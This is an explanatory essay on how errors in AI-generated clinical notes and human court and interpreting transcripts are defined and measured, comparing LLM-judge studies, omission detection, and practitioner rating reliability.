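In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), who work for the clinical documentation company Augnito, use this consultation to argue that many supposed hallucinations are ordinary medical reasoning. They generated SOAP notes from 100 anonymized transcripts and had an LLM judge check the claims in two ways. The literal judge had to flag anything nobody had directly stated, while the inference-aware judge could accept "a medically reasonable inference that a trained clinician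 would draw". On average, the literal judge flagged 35.2% of claims as hallucinations and the inference-aware judge 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%.

The study sorts claims into five tiers, one of which has two parts.

| Tier | In the conversation | In the note | Literal judge | Inference-aware judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | Penicillin gave the patient a rash | Penicillin allergy, rash | Accepts | Accepts |
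| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after eating and at night | "Postprandial and nocturnal pain" | Flags | Accepts |
| 2b. Drug name | Takes Zestril | Takes lisinopril, the generic name | Flags | Accepts |
| 3. Inference | Burning pain, daily ibuprofen, an *H. pylori* test | Peptic ulcer disease | Flags | Accepts |
| 4. Overreach | Nothing about colorectal cancer | Family history of colorectal cancer | Flags | Flags |
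| 5. Contradiction | Penicillin is the only allergy the patient mentions | Allergy to sulfonamides, another group of drugs | Flags | Flags |

The literal judge wrongly counts paraphrases and equivalent drug names as errors. Zestril and lisinopril are the same drug, and writing "postprandial" for "after I eat" is normal in a clinical note.

Diagnoses are harder to settle. Vachhani and colleagues worry that if developers penalize inference, their systems will produce notes that match the transcript but leave the plan unexplained. The concern is fair, since a colleague who sees an order for an *H. pylori* test would want to know what the doctor suspected. But the note should record what this doctor actually concluded, and the judge considers what a trained clinician would conclude. The doctor may have suspected an ulcer, or may have wanted the test result before making a diagnosis.

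A note can also state an inference more firmly than the evidence supports. The study's example of an acceptable inference is "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease), but the sample note drops the "likely". The inference-aware judge also accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist if his symptoms persisted. This is standard advice, but the doctor never gave it, and anyone reading the chart later would think the doctor had.

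The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% does not show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. In a note with 100 claims, the annotators could flag ten and the judge nine without having any in common. Vachhani and colleagues do not report agreement on individual claims, how many annotators there were or what instructions they followed. They thank only one person, a doctor, for checking the notes. They also gave the inference-aware judge a medical knowledge base and let it look for evidence in every part of the SOAP note, so the fall from 35.2% cannot be due to the inference rule alone. Augnito also has an interest in a definition that makes AI notes look better.

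The printed example raises further doubts. The judge accepted "in no acute distress", citing normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The patient says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note gives him a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is a pack a day for one year, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day, which he never said. Doctors use pack-years to decide whom to screen for lung cancer. The study's table of verdicts omits this claim but includes the colorectal cancer and sulfonamide errors, neither of which appears in the printed note.

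### Physical examinations over the telephone

A larger study found errors that an inference rule might excuse. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and collected 565 notes. They work for Composo, a company that sells AI evaluation tools. The consultations were recordings that used simulated patients or scripts rather than real patients.

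Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, once for each of eleven types of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each of those 5,898, and GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed. This panel upheld 618 findings, which came to roughly 265 distinct errors because several searches could find the same one. Of the notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one verified error.

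Some of the errors were dangerous by any definition. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so the invented allergy could have kept a patient from getting it. Another note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

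Two of the three scribes also recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues verified 42 findings of this kind in ten consultations, which amounted to about 13 distinct errors. They give no rate because they do not know how many of the other consultations were by telephone.

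Augnito's judge might well accept some of these examinations, because it treats "standard clinical summary statements" as supported if they fit the overall picture. "In no acute distress" fits a patient who talks calmly on the phone well enough, although nobody has seen her. The rash could pass because the judge accepts a claim if there is evidence for it anywhere in the facts from the conversation, and the patient had described the rash. The judge could fail to detect that the note presented the rash as something the clinician had seen.

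Augnito's judge might still catch the error because other parts of its instructions require it to flag procedures that nobody mentioned and details that contradict the conversation. The clinician's remark about being unable to examine the patient should therefore be enough, but many telephone calls contain no such remark. This is only a prediction until someone runs the judge on these notes.

A definition of error can allow inference without allowing invented examinations. Fox and colleagues also told their panel to excuse "justified clinical inference", and the telephone examinations still counted as errors. A colleague can question an inferred diagnosis by looking at the same symptoms, but a colleague who reads about an examination has no way to work out that it never took place.

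The census found similar errors about other events. One note recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic still had to book it. Another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the clinician had offered a choice between them. A third recorded "Thumb spica applied", although the clinician had proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace. A sensible rule could accept a tentative diagnosis that follows from the symptoms but require direct evidence for any action the note records as done.

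The 31.3% figure has its own problems. The scribes had no access to patient records, which a hospital's system might have used to fill in names and dates. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe used "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The census also had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it does not show whether AI notes contain more errors than the notes they replace.

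### The same notes under a different instruction

To find out how much their own standard affected the result, Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again. They kept the model, notes, transcripts and settings the same and changed only the review instruction and its closing question.

The original instruction was for the model to refute a proposed error "if at all defensible" and to reject it when uncertain. The new instruction was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

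| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Refute if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Refute if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel of three models | Refute if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised the share of upheld errors by almost 70 percentage points. Switching models had a smaller effect, but still doubled the share of notes with an error. A supplier could truthfully say that either 28% or 97% of these notes contain errors.

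A "strict" review can find many errors or few. Augnito's literal judge found many because it was strict about the notes, while the census panel found few because it was strict about accepting claims of error. A buyer who hears that a product passed a "strict review" needs to know which kind it was.

Changing the instruction affected the panel's rulings on some types of error much more than others. Under the earlier instruction, the panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, and under the new one it upheld 88.5%. This makes sense, because a misplaced sentence is easy to defend as accurate even if it is worth moving.

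The higher figure includes genuine errors that the lower one leaves out, according to the clinicians who checked the results. A physician on the research team and an independent clinician together examined 13 proposed errors that the panel had rated highly important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be genuine. The panel rejected 1,697 proposed errors of that kind. If even half were genuine, the number of findings in the census would more than double.

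Still, the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, including the ones the panel had upheld. None of the items was a deliberately false accusation, so the result doesn't rule out that the clinicians tended to agree with whatever they were shown. The census can show how much the instruction matters, but not which instruction gives the right answer.

The effect also appears outside this panel. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, who work for another vendor. In it, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2%.

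### Why earlier audits disagree about omissions

Three earlier audits of AI notes, by Biro, Anderson, Kernberg and their colleagues, found that most errors were omissions. Fox and colleagues compare their census with these audits, and their result is very different.

| Audit | What the researchers tested | Omissions as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes on scripted visits | 83% and 54% |
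| Anderson and colleagues | Five commercial scribes on 14 simulated visits | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, working from transcripts | 86.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes on 142 consultations | 23.1% |

Omissions probably make up a low share of the errors in the census because its panel was reluctant to call anything an omission. The search for omissions produced 1,284 candidates, and the panel upheld 6.1% of them, compared with 24.6% of proposed fabrications. If the panel had upheld omissions at the same rate as fabrications, there would have been about 316, more than any other type of error.

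Fabrications are easier to confirm than omissions. A reviewer can search the transcript for an invented drug and find that it isn't there. To confirm an omission, the reviewer must also decide that the missing fact belonged in the note, and a model instructed to refute anything debatable will often reject such findings. The earlier audits used human reviewers, who applied their own ideas of what a note should contain.

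Definitions of error also differ on facts recorded in the wrong section. Suppose the history mentions a penicillin allergy but the allergy list is empty. The census panel would count the allergy as recorded. Some other researchers count a fact as missing if it is not in the required section, since a nurse who checks only the allergy list would not see the allergy. Fox and colleagues had an LLM classify 40 of the omissions the panel had rejected, and it classified ten as rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. An earlier sample of 15 contained no such cases, so the true share is uncertain.

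Differences between products matter too. Biro's team used the same reviewers for both scribes, and the shares were still 29 percentage points apart.

The census looks less unusual when its results are expressed as a share of notes. It found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the *JMIR Medical Informatics* pilot, where physicians assessed drafts from their own visits. The methods were so different that the similarity could be a coincidence.

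### LLM judges rarely notice what is missing

If reviewers disagree about omissions, an automated judge might at least apply one standard consistently. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the census, tested whether such judges can find omissions.

The researchers needed notes in which a particular fact was known to be missing. For each consultation, they listed the facts in the transcript, corrected a note until it matched the list, and then made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering one thing. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of attempts failed a check, usually because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The main test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content, and 112 clean notes.

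The judge scored each flawed note and its clean version separately. Fox and colleagues then calculated

paired score = share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower + half the share of ties

One judge rated the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and rated both notes the same in 63%. Counting each tie as half, its paired score was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585, compared with 0.5 for a judge that guessed.

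The eight designs differed in whether the judge checked only for accuracy or also for completeness, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. Their paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Two of the designs showed the same gap with a judge from Google's Gemini family.

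Hospitals do not have a clean version of each note to compare it with, so the results for single notes are more relevant. The design with the best paired score caught 8.3% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the clean ones, which is hardly better than flagging notes at random. Asking a yes-or-no judge to check for completeness mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they had omissions. Detection rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but false alarms also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%.

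The judges in these tests had to answer without reasoning first, to reflect the cost limits of routine use. On a smaller set of notes, more reasoning raised one judge's paired score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. It also raised the scores for added and altered content, so the gap between those errors and omissions did not close.

LLM judges can also misclassify omissions. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) worked with Philips Healthcare on a test in which one LLM wrote artificial radiology reports and another judged their quality. According to Fox and colleagues, the judge confused omissions with a lack of grounding (statements the source does not support), while radiologists treated the two as separate problems. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) calls the overall results promising but acknowledges that the judge "had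 some limitations".

The confusion could lead an engineer to make the wrong fix. Suppose a scan shows a lung nodule and an old rib fracture, and the report's conclusion mentions only the fracture. The conclusion is fully grounded, but it omits the nodule, which needs follow-up. An engineer who saw a poor grounding score might make the system more cautious about what it includes, and it could then omit even more.

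### Why listing the facts first helps

A judge can look up an invented allergy in the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves no words in the note to check. A judge asked whether "anything" is missing therefore has no specific fact to look for. With a list of facts, it can answer smaller questions, such as whether the note records the patient's clindamycin allergy.

Fox and colleagues built a system that works in four steps:

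1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is present in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. Each flag identifies the missing fact, so a clinician knows what to look for.

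In a smaller test, the last step's rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, while a cut-off based on the percentage of facts covered caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. The percentage works less well because one missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes it. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%.

Giving an ordinary judge a list of facts raised its paired score only from 0.57 to 0.63 when it still gave the whole note a single score. Separate verdicts on each fact raised the paired score to 0.79.

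Listing and checking can also be combined in a single prompt, for about a tenth of the cost. The prompt was written by GEPA, the optimization program that Ellis and colleagues used for their transcription judge, and it worked only when the model had room to reason. This method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 6.2% of clean notes. However, it gives only a score, so the clinician has to find the omission.

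If 154 notes in 1,000 had an omission, as in the census, the four-step system and the single prompt would both miss most of them. The four-step system would catch about 38 and wrongly flag 23 other notes, while the single prompt would catch 57 and wrongly flag 52.

Those numbers come from notes with one planted error. When Fox and colleagues tried both methods on 261 notes from the census, the four-step system caught 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission but flagged 22.4% of the notes in which the panel had verified no error. For the single prompt, the figures were 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these false alarms may have been correct, because the panel had rejected so many proposed omissions, so a judge's false-alarm rate also depends on the definition of error. With a new cut-off for these notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and flagged 5.2% of those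 with no verified error.

In 57 notes, a fact was missing from its proper section but appeared elsewhere in the note. The four-step system flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. Whether the methods failed depends on whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing.

The four-step system looks only for missing facts, so a hospital would need a separate check for additions.

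The test may favour these methods, since Fox and colleagues also built the flawed notes from lists of facts. They had a physician judge ten notes on which the four-step system and an ordinary judge disagreed. The physician sided with the system every time, but was also one of the researchers. Another fact-listing method, with different prompts and a different model making the list, got a similar paired score (0.80), which is more reassuring. Nobody outside the team has yet confirmed that clinicians would regard the planted omissions as errors.

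### When the reference is wrong

Researchers often avoid these arguments by scoring an AI note against one that a clinician wrote for the same consultation. This assumes that the clinician's note is correct and complete.

Fox and colleagues compared 98 such reference notes, from two widely used public collections, with the matching transcripts. They did not count valid paraphrases as errors. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the collection with the higher average, 56% of discrepancies were missing facts. Others were outright errors or dropped the speaker's uncertainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

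The clinicians may still have written good notes, since a good note leaves things out, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of facts include more than ordinary documentation requires. But a scoring program that treats the clinician's note as a complete reference will penalize an AI note for including a correct fact the clinician left out. It will also give an AI note credit for repeating the clinician's mistake.

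The reverse problem occurs when the clinician records something that nobody said. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 45 rehabilitation sessions at one site. Therapists watch how patients walk and how much help they need, and the recording misses much of this. Five LLMs checked the 862 claims in the therapists' notes against the transcripts and, by majority vote, found no support for 475 of them (55%).

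A program that scored AI notes against the therapists' notes would count missing claims as omissions even when the transcript didn't support them, though no software could have found them in the recording. One model's drafts included about 39% of all the therapists' claims. They included 64% of the claims that the transcript supported and 17% of the rest. The 64% is a fairer measure of how well the model used the recording, but the 39% is still useful to a hospital because it shows how much the therapist would have to add.

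Hossain and colleagues also tried to repair the drafts by listing medical concepts from the transcript and adding the missing ones. An LLM judge found that the transcript supported 75% of the added claims. The other 25% may have been inventions or mistakes by the judge, and the researchers could not tell which. Yet the share of claims in the AI notes that matched the therapists' notes fell, on average, from 26.3% to 22.0%, because the therapists had chosen not to write down most of what was added.

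### What to ask about a quoted error rate

NHS England requires organizations that adopt an AI scribe to get the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. It doesn't set a standard for calculating that rate, as Fox and colleagues point out, so a supplier could meet the requirement with an accurate but almost meaningless figure.

A buyer's first question is whether an error rate is per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Asgari and colleagues in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes. If every note had 30 sentences and hallucinations occurred independently at that rate, about 36% of notes would contain at least one. Errors tend to cluster in the same notes, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the rate per sentence will nearly always be lower than the rate per note.

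The buyer also needs the exact instructions that the reviewers followed, whether they were people or software. A few test cases can reveal more than a general definition. The buyer could ask whether the reviewers would have flagged a diagnosis that the doctor implied but never stated, a rash that the patient described by telephone but the note listed as an examination finding, or an allergy that appeared only in the history. One vendor reported that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information. A buyer couldn't tell from that percentage that the vendor counted missing information as a defect only if the gap was major or critical, though that may be a sensible choice.

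The error rate also depends on what the reviewers compared the notes with and which errors they looked for. The census did not cover wrong drug codes or stigmatizing language, so it does not measure how common those are. If an LLM checked the notes, the supplier should be able to say how many known omissions the LLM caught and how many error-free notes it flagged. The buyer could test whether it catches omissions by deleting an allergy from some correct notes and running the check again.

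Error rates from two suppliers are comparable only if both products processed the same consultations and the same reviewers applied the same instructions. Even then, a different instruction may change the ranking. In the sample of 115 notes, the share of proposed errors that the panel upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the more generous instruction, the ratio was only 1.2, and the two worst scribes swapped ranks.

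A hospital could run its own comparison. The automated checking in the census cost about $530 for 565 notes. A hospital that used real consultations would need permission to send them to the model providers. To separate two products ten percentage points apart, it would also need more than 115 notes. With 115, the 95% confidence interval for the share with an error ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide.

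The hospital should include some of its clinicians' own notes in the same test. In the study of Suki's scribe, reviewers reported hallucinations in a fifth of the specialists' notes too. Without that comparison, a buyer could not tell how much of an error rate came from the software and how much from a standard that many doctors' notes would fail.

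## How far can the professions' own judgement be relied on?

Practitioners understand things about faithfulness that engineers can miss, such as why a witness's hesitation matters. One response to the disputes over metrics would be to let practitioners set the standard and judge each system against it. This approach is limited because practitioners can't always reliably recognize a faithful rendering and don't always agree on what one is.

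### Court reporters and African American English

*Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested how accurately 27 court reporters working in Philadelphia's courts transcribed African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All of the reporters held certificates that require at least 95% accuracy.

Jones and Kalbfeld explain the method in a blog post with the same title. Nine native speakers of the dialect recorded 83 sentences from real speech. The reporters heard each sentence twice at high volume, then had ten seconds to finish writing it down. They also had to paraphrase it in "classroom English".

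| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Words transcribed correctly | 82.9% |
| Sentences transcribed correctly | 59.5% |
| Transcriptions with an error that changed who, what, when or where | 31% |
| Sentences paraphrased correctly | 33% |

No court reporter reached 95% accuracy. One wrote "He's bindling me" for "He don't eat meat", which a reader could at least recognize as an error. Another transcribed "He don't be in that neighborhood" as "We going to be in this neighborhood", which in a real case could place the speaker at the scene of a crime.

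The 82.9% figure probably understates how accurate these reporters are over a whole day in court. The researchers chose sentences with distinctive features of the dialect, and the reporters heard them without the context a hearing provides. But the reporters said the audio was better than they were used to and the voices resembled those they heard at work.

Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones, and experienced reporters did not do significantly better than newer ones. The study included only 27 people, so it could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no reason to expect that experience solves the problem.

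Two court reporters' associations pointed out in *NCRA and PCRA respond to article on accuracy of transcription* (The JCR, 2019) that reporters do not paraphrase testimony, and that in a real hearing they could have interrupted, asked for an interpreter or checked the live transcript with the people present. The point about paraphrasing is fair, because transcribing and understanding are partly separate skills. Some reporters in the study transcribed a sentence perfectly and then misunderstood it. But the transcription results don't depend on the paraphrases.

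Interrupting helps only if the reporter notices a problem. Jones told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that people who speak another dialect tend to assume they understand African American English "whether or not they actually do". A reporter has a reason to interrupt after writing "He's bindling me", but not after writing a mistaken but plausible sentence about a neighborhood.

Court reporters do sometimes interrupt to check what a witness said. *Language on Trial* (King and Rickford, 2023) reproduces testimony by Rachel Jeantel, who was on the phone with Trayvon Martin shortly before George Zimmerman killed him. When Jeantel said "second later", the reporter queried it, and she answered "A couple second later". According to Jones and Kalbfeld, however, courts officially encourage such questions but strongly discourage them in practice.

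### What the certification exam leaves out

The reporters had passed exams in speed, accuracy and technical vocabulary, but those exams rely mainly on the way lawyers and judges speak. Alger (2021) notes in *More Than What Meets the Ear* that nobody requires reporters to be proficient in any nonstandard dialect.

A reporter could also do badly on one witness and still have a good overall score. Suppose she gets 98% of the words right when lawyers and the judge speak, and 83% when the witness does. If the witness speaks a tenth of the words, her overall accuracy is

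0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 83% = 96.5%

which is above the 95% threshold, although the worst errors are in the evidence. An exam that set a separate pass mark for each kind of speech would catch this.

Another problem, according to Alger, is that readers expect reporters to "clean up" speech that seems ungrammatical. Federal rules forbid this, but a reporter who doesn't know the dialect may change a speaker's meaning without realizing it. In African American English, "She been married", with the stress on "been", means that she married long ago and is still married. Corrected to "She's been married", it would suggest to many readers that the marriage was over.

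Jones and his colleagues wanted certification to include the dialect, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported, and Alger made a similar proposal two years later. Jones also helped develop a training course for transcribers. The problem appears to persist. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, compared private transcription services, both human and AI, on Black English and Standard American English. Both kinds made more mistakes on Black English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that mattered legally. Walker's comparison includes a result for standard English under the same conditions, which the Philadelphia percentages lack, but its human transcribers were not courtroom stenographers.

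Replacing people with software would not necessarily help. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five speech recognition models on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Word error rates rose when speakers left out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", which is normal in African American English. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the effect of these omissions did not consistently shrink. They also cite a comparison of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, in which the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents did not reliably narrow.

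### Clients who all want fidelity

Skill is one problem, and another is that the people who use interpreters disagree about what fidelity requires. Downie and Moorkens describe several surveys on this. At a philosophy conference that Ebru Diriker studied, all the clients said that the most important quality in interpreting was "fidelity to the meaning of the original speech", but no two of them agreed on what that meant.

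When Şeyda Eraslan asked clients about interpreting in general, they described the interpreter as an uninvolved conduit. But when she asked what interpreters should do at the event the clients were attending, they wanted the interpreter to explain culture-specific terms and clear up misunderstandings. A court interpreter who did this would break the rule against explaining testimony.

In a 2009 survey by Lee, 67% of legal professionals saw interpreters as translation machines and 54% as facilitators of communication, so some must have chosen both. Only 6% saw them as cultural experts, yet 47% wanted them to convey the meaning of culture-bound expressions. This may not be much of a contradiction, although Downie and Moorkens regard it as a mild version of the one Eraslan found. An interpreter who renders "con las manos en la masa" as "red-handed" has conveyed the meaning of a culture-bound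 expression, as the courts' own codes require, without giving evidence about Spanish culture.

More troublingly, Lee also found that the legal professionals expected interpreters to reproduce a speaker's grammatical errors, but almost half admitted that such errors made them suspect a problem with the interpreting. An interpreter who reproduces the errors could therefore lose the trust of the lawyers who want her to do so, and a colleague who quietly corrects the witness's grammar might score higher in a satisfaction survey.

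These surveys suggest that asking people to rank "accuracy" on a list of qualities is not very informative, because nearly everyone will put it near the top. It would be more useful to show them several renderings of the same sentence, tell them where each would be used, and ask which ones they would accept.

### Two raters and 220 emergency notes

Clinicians also differ when they grade notes. The developers of the PDQI-9, a nine-item scale for rating medical notes, had reported good agreement between physicians. In *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful* (2017), Walker, Wang and colleagues tested the scale on 220 notes from an Australian emergency department, half from doctors working with human scribes and half from doctors working alone. An emergency physician and either a senior nurse or a senior trainee doctor rated each note.

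The two raters' total scores were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. One rater gave a note 18 out of 45, and the other gave the same note 41. The researchers also had all nine raters score four notes chosen to represent good and poor quality. The scores did not distinguish the good notes from the poor ones.

Simpler questions did not produce much more agreement than chance:

- **Does the note contain errors or omissions?** Raters agreed on 55% of notes. Since they said yes about 42% of the time, random answers would have matched on about 51%.
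- **Could you manage the patient from this note?** Raters agreed on 88%, which sounds much better. But they said yes about 92% of the time, so random answers would have matched on about 85%.

The study is strong evidence against giving clinicians the PDQI-9 without preparation, but weaker evidence that they can't judge notes. The raters had no training in the scale and had not agreed on standards. They spent two to four minutes on each note and saw only one consultation, whereas the developers' physicians took seven to ten minutes and could read the whole medical history. One rater gave every note a 4 for accuracy, saying it was impossible to judge without having been at the consultation. The objection was reasonable, but those scores were meaningless.

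Some of the disagreement may come from differences in people's jobs. Walker and colleagues list many people who use an emergency note, including ward nurses, family doctors, billing staff, lawyers and the patient. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, 18 physicians and 12 psychologists gave AI notes the same average score, 4.3 out of 5, but for succinctness the physicians gave 4.7 and the psychologists 3.7. The groups differed significantly only on this item, so the difference could be due to chance. The software could also have written more than psychologists want in their records.

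### Summaries that are mostly right

People may also apply a looser rule than the one researchers think they are applying. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined collections of summaries that researchers use to test faithfulness metrics. Each summary has one human label, faithful or unfaithful. In principle, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If supported sentences count as 1 and unsupported ones as 0, the two possible rules are

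strict rule = the lowest sentence score

averaging rule = the sum of the sentence scores / the number of sentences

A summary with two supported sentences and one invented sentence scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the averaging rule. An annotator who judges by general impression might well call it faithful.

Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge every sentence, then compared both scores, the average and the strict rule, with the human labels in four collections. The average was closer to the human labels for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. With the largest model and the largest collection, the correlation with the human labels was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the strict rule.

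The models' own mistakes could have produced this pattern, since one false alarm reduces the strict score to zero but barely changes the average. To check, an annotator labelled 492 sentences by hand, and the models' error rates were low enough to rule out that explanation under the researchers' assumptions. The annotator also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

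Some of these errors were less serious than they sound. In the largest collection, many were bits of website text in the summaries, which a sensible reader would ignore. The people who labelled the summaries were also not clinicians or interpreters checking work in their own field. Still, a doctor who signs an AI-written note has a similar task, and may be more likely to miss a sentence that reverses what the patient said about warfarin when the other nine are correct.

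The bias also affects the metrics, because a metric that doesn't penalise an invented sentence can match the human labels better than one that does. Asking annotators to judge each sentence would help, although a sentence can contain several claims. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they split sentences into smaller claims.

### Jobs, standing and sales

The professions have a stake in how faithfulness is defined. In court reporting, a demanding standard protects litigants, but it can also protect reporters who are already certified. The National Court Reporters Association both certifies reporters and campaigns against automatic transcription. According to an estimate in The Wall Street Journal (2026), the number of court reporters in the US has fallen 21% in a decade, to fewer than 23,000, and more courts are allowing digital recording.

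The rival association, AAERT, represents people who work with recordings and has its own interests. Its *2025 Court Reporting Industry Trends Report* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty its members face to barriers in state law. Both associations can point to litigants who need an accurate record, and each recommends a solution that would give its members more work.

A profession's argument can be right even when it serves the profession's interests, but it is worth checking whether the profession applies the argument to itself. The NCRA has used the higher error rates for Black speakers as a reason to keep automatic transcription out of the courts. A letter in ABA Journal's *Letters* made a similar case, citing Stanford research in which software was 80% accurate for white speech and 65% for Black speech. The Philadelphia reporters, at 82.9% accuracy, may have been better than the software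 of that period, although the recordings were different. But people also make more errors on Black English, so the gap alone can't justify excluding only the software. The consistent position would be to test both reporters and software on the same recordings and publish the results by dialect.

Interpreters' views of their role can also match their interests. In a Brazilian study by Machado and Downie, legal professionals mainly wanted interpreters not to interrupt the proceedings, while interpreters saw their role as a reason for greater professionalization.

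Vendors have the opposite incentive, to favour definitions under which their products make few errors. Fox and colleagues complain that none of the vendor evaluations they cite includes its full method. But their own employer sells evaluation tools, so it benefits if hospitals believe that AI notes contain hidden errors. They did publish their prompts and verdicts, so a sceptical vendor can rerun the analysis.

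Researchers sometimes report results that don't help them. Several members of the team that tested the PDQI-9 on emergency notes were involved in the hospital's scribe programme. Notes written with scribes scored about the same as notes written without them, which would have been a convenient finding to report. The team instead called the results uninterpretable because the scale was unreliable.

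### What patients and witnesses know

Speakers know some things about their own words that neither practitioners nor engineers know. Jeantel had to deny in court that she had made a statement that the transcript of her earlier deposition attributed to her. Jones listened to the tape and concluded that she was right, as did two other linguists.

A witness's objection to a transcript can't settle the dispute alone, because she may regret something she really did say. But it is a reason to check the recording, preferably with someone who knows the dialect. King and Rickford describe a British police interview in which a speaker of Jamaican Creole said he dropped to the ground when he heard shots, but the transcript read "I drop the gun". An interpreter who knew the language checked the transcript against the recording and corrected it.

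Patients can catch errors that a recording wouldn't reveal. A patient knows whether the doctor examined her, so she could object if the note of a telephone call described a physical examination. She can also say that she has never had diabetes, or that the anxiety medication listed as hers belongs to her husband. She is less able to judge whether a tentative diagnosis follows from her symptoms, or to notice that the note leaves out a detail whose importance nobody explained to her.

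People who depend on an interpreter find faithfulness harder to judge. The researcher Miriam Shlesinger asked whether clients know "what's good for them", since they can't follow the original. They can still tell whether they understood the answer and whether it fitted their question. A defendant who receives a fluent reply about the wrong charge may be the first to suspect a mistake.

Speakers can also report harms that an error rate doesn't measure. In research that Mojarad and Tang cite, African American users said that recognition errors made them feel "othered", and that they changed how they spoke so that the software would understand them. The software's error rate would then improve because the speakers had adapted to it. In court, a witness who concentrates on sounding standard may give shorter or less natural answers, and even a perfect transcript wouldn't show what she would otherwise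 have said.

### Which disagreements training can remove

Some disagreements come from gaps in knowledge. Once a court reporter learns what "She been married" means, she has no reason to defend a transcript in which the marriage is over. According to Jones and Kalbfeld, the Philadelphia reporters wanted this kind of training. The emergency clinicians might also have agreed more if they had practised on the same notes and settled what a score of 4 meant. Fox and colleagues gave a physician a written guide to severity, and the physician's grades matched those already assigned for 14 of 20 missing facts and differed by only one grade for the other six.

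Other disagreements would remain even if everyone involved had perfect knowledge. Downie and Moorkens describe research in prisons where some inmates interpreted for others. Fellow prisoners wanted the interpreters to be cultural brokers, while staff expected them to advocate for the staff. Teaching the interpreters more vocabulary would not reconcile those demands. Likewise, a billing clerk and a night nurse can both read the same note correctly and disagree about what is missing from it.

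Training can also hide a disagreement about purpose. If a hospital teaches nurses to grade notes the way physicians do, the two groups' scores will become more similar, but the nurses may still lack information they need on the ward. The two eye specialists who judged transcription errors had a kappa of only 0.54 and settled their differences by discussion. That was a practical way to build a test, but the agreed labels don't show which differences came from misreading and which from different views of what matters to a patient.

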